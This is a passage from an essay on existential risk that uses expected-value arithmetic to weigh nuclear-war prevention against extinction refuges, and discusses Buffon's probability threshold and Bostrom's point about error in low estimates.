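A risk of 1 in 1,350 is about the same as an average American's risk of dying on the roads over six years, and governments spend heavily on road safety. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon, an early advocate of ignoring small probabilities, set his threshold at 1 in 10,000, and the extinction risk in the second row is above it.

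Extremely low estimates are also suspect because the analysis behind them may be wrong. Bostrom points out that the chance of such an error can account for most of the risk. Suppose a study estimates a one-in-a-million chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction, but there is a 1% chance that the study is seriously flawed. If the chance of extinction would be 1% in that case, the overall chance is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the study's estimate.

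The puzzle begins to matter in the lower rows of the table, which cover the chance that a single decision prevents extinction. Even there, the case for preventing nuclear war rarely depends on how the puzzle is resolved. A policy that removes 1% of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe has a 1 in 2,500 chance of preventing one. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the policy saves an expected 320,000 lives, not counting people not yet born.

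The puzzle is unavoidable when a policy would accept a greater danger to people alive today to make extinction slightly less likely. Suppose a government moves money from arms control to remote refuges. The chance of a war that kills 800 million people rises from 4% to 5%, which adds 8 million expected deaths. The chance of extinction falls by one in a million, even after counting the additional danger of war. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the refuges save 10 billion lives in expectation, and the government should build them. If humanity faces a continuing extinction risk of 0.1% per century, the refuges save only about 1 million, which is too few to justify the 8 million expected deaths. Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction to within one in a million, so the government would be accepting those deaths for a benefit it could only guess at.
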